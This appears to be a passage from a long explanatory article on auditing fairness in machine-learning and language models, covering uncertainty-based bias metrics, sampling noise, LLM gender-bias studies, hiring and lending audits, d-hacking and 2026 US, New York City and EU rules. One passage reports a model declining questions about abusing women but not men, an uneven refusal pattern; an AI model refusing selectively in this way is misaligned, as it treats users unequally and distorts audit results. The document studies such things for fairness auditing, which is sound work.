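UCerF has a more serious problem with the ambiguous sentences. They have no right answer, so desirability equals certainty. For example, if a sentence says that an engineer and a nurse argued because "he" or "she" was late, a model could be 99% sure that "he" is the engineer and 99% sure that "she" is the nurse. Its UCerF would be 1 because it was equally certain both times, even though it followed the stereotype completely.

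On WinoBias's ambiguous sentences, Mistral-7B had the highest UCerF, and the paper infers that it behaved the same way for both pronouns. The score shows only that the model was about equally certain for both. In the multiple-choice version, Mixtral-8x7B had a perplexity of 1.002 and a UCerF of 0.998, but a model that certain would score close to 1 whatever it answered. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the probability of the same occupation, such as "engineer", under each pronoun.

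*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) tested how well six open models' confidence in male and female pronouns was calibrated. Its Gender-ECE score averages the calibration errors for the two genders, so it can hide a difference between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same Gender-ECE, at 0.111 and 0.107, but Llama's errors are 0.112 for male pronouns and 0.109 for female ones, while Qwen's are 0.052 and 0.162. The test also treats the pronoun that human annotators considered more stereotypical as the correct one. Good calibration therefore means that a model's confidence matches human stereotypes, so it is little evidence of fairness.

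### From single words to whole answers

All these measures rely on the probability of a single word or letter, and a model that writes more may behave differently. In the UCerF study, nearly all the models became more certain when they reasoned in writing before answering the WinoBias questions. Mistral-7B rose from last of eight models to first, as its UCerF increased from 0.778 to 0.916 and its accuracy from 87.5% to 95.1%. Falcon-40B fell from second to seventh.

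Averaging token probabilities over a long answer creates another distortion. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that tokens tend to become more probable as an answer goes on, with the average log probability rising by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. If a model wrote longer answers about men than about women, averaging would make it look more confident about men.

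*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the meaning of whole answers. The method generates several answers for each group and measures how similar they are. It then tests statistically whether answers for different groups differ more than answers for the same group do.

Auditors often have to work with generated text because companies may not disclose token probabilities. Partly for this reason, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) focus on measures of generated content in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*. They also consider these measures more reliable. But text-based measures aren't necessarily better. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) rejects one alternative, which checks whether one statement follows from another.

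Auditors may not control the sampling either. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1, according to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). Where auditors can vary the settings, their choice may change the result. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) found this in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. In one such model, adding a fairness term to a standard training method made the bias score vary more across settings.

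### Separating bias from randomness

The simplest sampling test is to ask a model the same question twice, changing only the person's group, and count how often the answer changes. But sampled answers also change when the question stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens with medical recommendations. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same case. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, four of them small open ones, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

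Suppose a model gives a particular answer with probability $p$ for one group and $q$ for the other. If the auditor takes one answer for each, the chance that they differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The first part on the right is the average rate at which the model would change its answer even if the group stayed the same. Only the last term comes from the difference between the groups. In the nurse example, the answers differ 42% of the time, with 33 percentage points coming from randomness and 9 from the 30-point gap between the groups. An auditor who measured the randomness using only "his" would get 48%, which is more than the 42% for a change of pronoun, and might conclude that the pronoun made no difference.

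A better test is the direction of the changes. When the two answers differ, the right one goes with "her" six times out of seven. If the pronoun didn't matter, the split would be equal. An auditor with many sentences needs only one answer per pronoun for each sentence. With a single sentence, even ten answers per pronoun would leave an error margin of about ±0.36 around the gap of 0.30.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always eliminate disagreements between a model's answers, and it can hide the effect that the auditor wants to find. It eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but answers from a model hosted by another company still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. In the nurse example, the model always answers correctly at temperature 0, but users with a higher setting would still get more wrong answers for "his".

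Comparisons of several groups need another correction. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on job applications, loan applications and medical cases, changing only the names to suggest one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the range of scores across the six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of a substantial disparity. But the range of six random values from a bell curve is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six values with two. The noise estimate should use the range of six identical runs.

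Measures that compare whole distributions of answers are biased upward, as described earlier for ABCC and ABROCA. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compares the salaries a model guesses for people of different races, using a distance that is zero when the distributions match. With five answers per question, the distance was 0.017, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.015 to 0.052. The estimate is close to the bottom of the interval, a typical sign that resampling has added noise.

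### Repeated answers from newer models

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In the first of two tests, they showed each model 40 short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked it to imagine the writer. They repeated each question ten times, using a fresh chat each time. For each kind of phrase, they scored how often the imagined writers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

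Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones, so it readily generated boys with feminine interests but hardly ever girls with masculine ones. Mistral Small 4 had the opposite gap, scoring 0.16 for feminine phrases and 0.39 for masculine ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had almost no gap between the two scores.

In the second test, models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version up to 50 times.

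| Average rating | Torture a woman | Torture a man | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.22 | 5.44 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 4.79 | 5.06 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.84 | 6.20 | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Averages alone would hide an important difference between Claude Fable 5 and Mistral Small 4. Both often averaged near the middle of the scale, but Fable's answers clustered tightly there, while Mistral's were spread over most of it. A user of Mistral could get opposite answers to the same question on different days.

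Bolzoni and Capraro found a statistically significant gender gap in at least one test for eight of the ten models. The count includes gaps of very different sizes. Fable's gap for torture is 0.1 points, significant because its answers hardly varied, while GPT-5.5's is over four points. Fifty answers also give a precise result only for one wording of one question, and small changes in wording can matter. In a SynthBias sentence about a baker, changing "amazing pastries" to "delicious pastries" lowered Falcon-40B's UCerF from 0.92 to 0.79.

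Refusals can also be part of a disparity. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. Bolzoni and Capraro treated the refusals as missing data, so the averages in the table leave this difference out.

### Whether these tests predict unfair decisions

A model that associates nurses with women won't necessarily reject male applicants for nursing jobs. Truong and colleagues argue that a valid test has to specify the benefit or harm at stake, which factors shouldn't affect it and which may. For the lender, these could be the loan, the applicant's group and the applicant's ability to repay. A pronoun test involves no benefit that a person might receive or lose.

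In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), models linked certain names and genders with certain jobs when generating text, but showed little or no average gap between groups when scoring job candidates against a clear job description. The researchers caution that finding no significant difference doesn't make a model neutral. An average can also conceal differences. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), gender and ethnicity had little weight overall, but the model's scoring still varied with both.

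Morla and colleagues found a small, consistent effect of names in some of their hiring tests. Names suggesting white men scored lowest, by up to about a third of the standard deviation between identical runs. Equal token probabilities might still lead to unequal actions once software turns sampled text into decisions. Morla and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to test this, but the models they tried didn't show the predicted pattern.

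The order in which candidates are presented can affect a model's choice much more than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) had models choose between candidates and then reversed the order. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the measure of demographic preference in hiring was +0.68 in one order and −0.91 in the other. Half the difference, 0.80, reflects a preference for whoever came first. The average, −0.11, is a slight preference for marginalised candidates. An auditor who used only one order could have reported severe discrimination in either direction. The second order had only one run per scenario, so part of the shift may be random.

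Language models can favour some groups of candidates even when CVs omit names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs written by a language model for the Singapore job market. The models could still infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke, and gender from hobbies and activities. CVs that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women, and asking the models to explain their choices didn't reliably help. The CVs contained deliberately noticeable cues, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real applications. The models also differed enough that the researchers recommend a separate audit for each deployment.

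## Choosing a remedy and reporting the result

An audit can reveal several problems at once, and the remedy for one may not fix another. For example, if equally plausible models make different predictions for group B, a larger test set will help measure the disagreement more precisely but won't reduce it.

| Finding | Response | What won't help |
|---|---|---|
| A gap at other thresholds | Correct the calibration, or show that the threshold matches a real standard, such as the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even | Reporting only the threshold where the gap is zero |
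| A wide error margin | Test more people from the smaller group | Adjusting the model until the estimate looks better |
| Wrong labels | Recheck the original records, then retrain and retest | Collecting more records with the same errors |
| High epistemic uncertainty | Train on more, and more varied, records from that group | More records of people the models already agree about |
| High aleatoric uncertainty | Record better features, or use a human reviewer who has other information | More records with the same features |

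It makes sense to start with the labels, because correcting them can change the other findings. In the lending example, the records show that 80% of people in group B who scored 0.6 repaid. If the lender wrongly recorded 20 of the group's repayers as defaulters, including 5 who scored 0.6, the true rate at that score is 85%. A lender that needs an 85% repayment rate to break even would seem right to refuse these people under the old labels, but not under the corrected ones.

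Lee and colleagues also ask how much of the existing inequality a lender should try to correct, which data alone can't settle. For instance, discrimination in the job market may make women a higher credit risk than men. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce that difference, so the lender has to decide whether to accept it.

### Training a model to show equal uncertainty

A developer could respond to a gap in uncertainty between groups by adding a training penalty for it. The penalty can remove the gap from the audit without giving the model any more information about group B.

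Models can easily satisfy the penalty by all giving the same predictions. If all five models in the earlier example gave Tom 0.6, his epistemic uncertainty would fall from 0.072 to zero, but the training data would still contain no more people like him. Five models trained on a different sample might all give him 0.45, and he would not get the loan. The lender would also no longer get the warning that could have sent his case to a reviewer. The penalty could also be satisfied without helping anyone if the models disagreed more about group A.

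To find out whether uncertainty has really fallen, the auditor can repeat the retraining and calibration checks described earlier.

### Lending decisions over time

More varied data can be hard to get, because a lender sees repayment only for the loans it grants. In their April 2026 study, Lee and colleagues simulated 20,000 applicants arriving over successive quarters and compared five ways of deciding who gets a loan:

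| Method | How it treats uncertain applicants |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Applies the threshold to everyone |
| Random exploration | Also lends to some applicants with middling scores, picked at random |
| Weighted exploration | Does the same, but favours those with higher scores |
| Uncertainty-aware exploration | Picks at random among applicants whose 95% interval includes the threshold |
| Counterfactual utility | Includes the estimated gains and losses from rejected applicants in training |

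Under the fourth method, with a threshold of 0.5, an applicant scoring 0.45 ± 0.10 could get an exploratory loan, but one scoring 0.45 ± 0.02 could not. In the main comparison, the lender set aside 5% of each quarter for exploration.

No method was best under every kind of bias. Counterfactual utility did well on most fairness measures when the bias affected repayment or the way the lender recorded it. But it did worst when a biased proxy replaced applicants' incomes, because the proxy's error carried over into its estimates for rejected applicants. When the proxy's effect also depended on the group, all five methods left large gaps. Weighted exploration earned the most in nearly every condition.

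The results for counterfactual utility need particular caution. The main text reports little or no loss of profit from this method, but the appendix consistently ranks it as the least profitable. The published training formula also contradicts the paper's definition of utility. Suppose a good loan earns £40 and a bad one loses £100. Rejecting someone with a 90% chance of repaying is then worth −£86 on average under the definition, but +£26 under the training formula. Unless this is a misprint, the method rewards the lender for turning away good borrowers.

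Exploration also has a drawback for applicants, because a random draw can give two similar people different answers. Lee and colleagues warn that this may break discrimination law. The lender should therefore limit exploratory lending and get legal advice before starting it.

### Picking the best-looking of many models

An organisation that trains many models and reports only the fairest can mislead both the auditor and itself. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers reanalyse their data until a result becomes statistically significant.

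Suppose a lender trains several models that would all approve 50% of group A and 35% of group B in the long run. The true gap is 0.15 and the limit is 0.1. In a test on 1,000 and 200 applicants, the standard error of the gap is 0.037, so each model has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ models passes is $1-0.91^k$:

| Models tested | Chance that at least one passes |
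|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 85% |

Results from models tested on the same sample tend to be positively correlated, which lowers these figures. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false pass among 20 models is about 49%. Testing the winner on a fresh sample brings the chance back to 9%. The equivalence test described earlier would cut it to under 3% even with 20 independent tries.

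Black, Gillis and Hall found the same effect in Boston mortgage records. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the gap in positive predictions between women and men, using ten random divisions of the data. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice as large as any other model's. But in one division its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that division could present logistic regression as the fairest model, even though it was the least fair on average.

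Testing a model in a favourable place can be just as misleading. For logistic regression trained and tested on records from Boston's county, the gap was 8.7 points, but it rose to 30.6 points in more rural areas nearby.

Searching for a fairer model is still worthwhile, and US employment law encourages it, since an employer can lose a case if a less discriminatory alternative exists. The lender needs to test its chosen model on data it didn't use to make the choice. Black, Gillis and Hall also recommend that companies commit to a testing plan in advance and record every analysis they run. A regulator could test models on a hidden set of applicants, but would have to change the set regularly because developers can gradually tailor their models even to data they never see.

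### Audit samples altered to look fair

Some companies may cheat on a fairness audit by altering the data sample they give the auditor to improve their score. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies this scenario, in which a supervisory authority with access to the full data then checks whether the sample is representative. The researchers created altered samples from seven datasets and applied seven statistical tests, including tests based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances.

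The table gives the ratio of positive decisions between groups, using the highest value that got past all seven tests. Each sample contained either 10% or 20% of the full data.

| Dataset | True ratio | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health cover | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
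| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Recent income data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In three of the seven datasets, a model that failed the four-fifths test could appear to pass without detection. In the other four, the detection tests kept the ratio well below 0.8. These are the best results from many attempts, so they show what a persistent company could achieve, not how often a single altered sample would succeed.

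The fraud data had the largest false improvement, probably because only about 1% of outcomes are positive. A 10% sample has 2,000 records, so it would contain about 20 positive cases. If a model approved 10 people from each of two equal groups, the ratio would be 1.0, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.42 to 2.4. An auditor who asked for an error margin would have seen that the sample was too small to support a pass.

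As with fairness gaps, small samples make differences harder to detect, so passing the tests doesn't prove that a sample is representative. Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and a combination of tests, since some alterations that pass one test fail another. They also advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample. If the auditor draws it at random, the company would have to falsify the full dataset to get the same result.

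### What the rules require in late 2026

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, US employment law can prohibit a hiring practice because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) explains that the person suing has traditionally had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could then defend the practice as serving a legitimate business purpose, but would still lose if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

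The four-fifths rule helps with the first step, but courts treat it as a rule of thumb. They usually also want the plaintiff to show that the disparity isn't due to chance, although the Supreme Court has declined to set a fixed statistical test. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a company that calls its model fair should likewise have to show that its passing score isn't due to chance.

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the four-fifths guidelines would presume that selection procedures are job-related. It would also require plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination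 law, replied that the opinion conflicts with decades of Supreme Court decisions.

The EEOC now prioritizes intentional discrimination, as AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* describes. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the four-fifths guidelines. When the National Law Review reported the plan, the agency had not issued a final rule, but its timetable projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to interpret the guidelines in their own way.

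Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still apply to AI hiring tools.

New York City has a more specific rule for automated hiring tools, Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers can use a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates. The audit reports impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median. The city sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require error margins.

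Using the median reduces the score distribution to a single threshold. In the lending example, the median of all 1,200 scores is 0.5, and half of each group scores above it. The impact ratio would be 1.0, although nobody in group B scores above 0.6.

The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But companies still largely decide for themselves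 whether the law covers their tools, which Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises.

The EU AI Act is broader, covering credit scoring as well as hiring. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, so a lender should confirm the date in the current text.

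| Rule | Accepts a single ratio? | Requires error margins? | Requires whole distributions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Yes, as a first check | No, but significance can change the result | No |
| US disparate-impact cases | Usually not | Courts usually want statistical significance | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, one for each group | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Sets no particular measure | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

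A lender can therefore comply with every numerical requirement in the table and still miss the problems in the lending example.

### A model report for the lending example

Suppose the lender has now checked all 1,200 labels and found the 20 errors in group B and none in group A. Before the audit, it had chosen 0.1 as the largest acceptable gap. The table gives the 90% intervals that the equivalence test uses.

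| Check | Group A | Group B | Gap and 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate at 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 (−0.06 to 0.06) | Shown to be within the limit |
| True positive rate at 0.5, original labels | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 (−0.07 to 0.07) | Passed, but the labels were wrong |
| True positive rate at 0.5, corrected labels | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.17) | Gap detected, and possibly above the limit |
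| False positive rate at 0.5, corrected labels | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | Shown to be within the limit |
| Approval rate at 0.7 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.27) | Well above the limit |

A single ratio would hide most of this. The approval ratio at 0.5 is 1.0, and even the corrected true positive rates have a ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test.

The gap at 0.7 still has to be judged against the lender's break-even point. With the corrected labels, 85 of the 100 people in group B who scored 0.6 repaid, with a 95% interval of 77% to 91%, which is enough to show that they meet a 75% standard. If the lender needs 85%, the data don't show whether they meet it, and the result should be reported as unresolved.

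The lender can state that approval rates at a threshold of 0.5 differ by less than ten percentage points. It can't claim that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and it shouldn't raise the threshold to 0.7 without justifying the effect on group B. The report should also state how many models the lender tried, who chose the test sample and which data the lender used to select the final model.

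The next step is to retrain the model on the corrected labels and look for features that better distinguish between applicants in group B. These results won't apply to the new model, so the auditor should test it on a fresh random sample with more people from group B.
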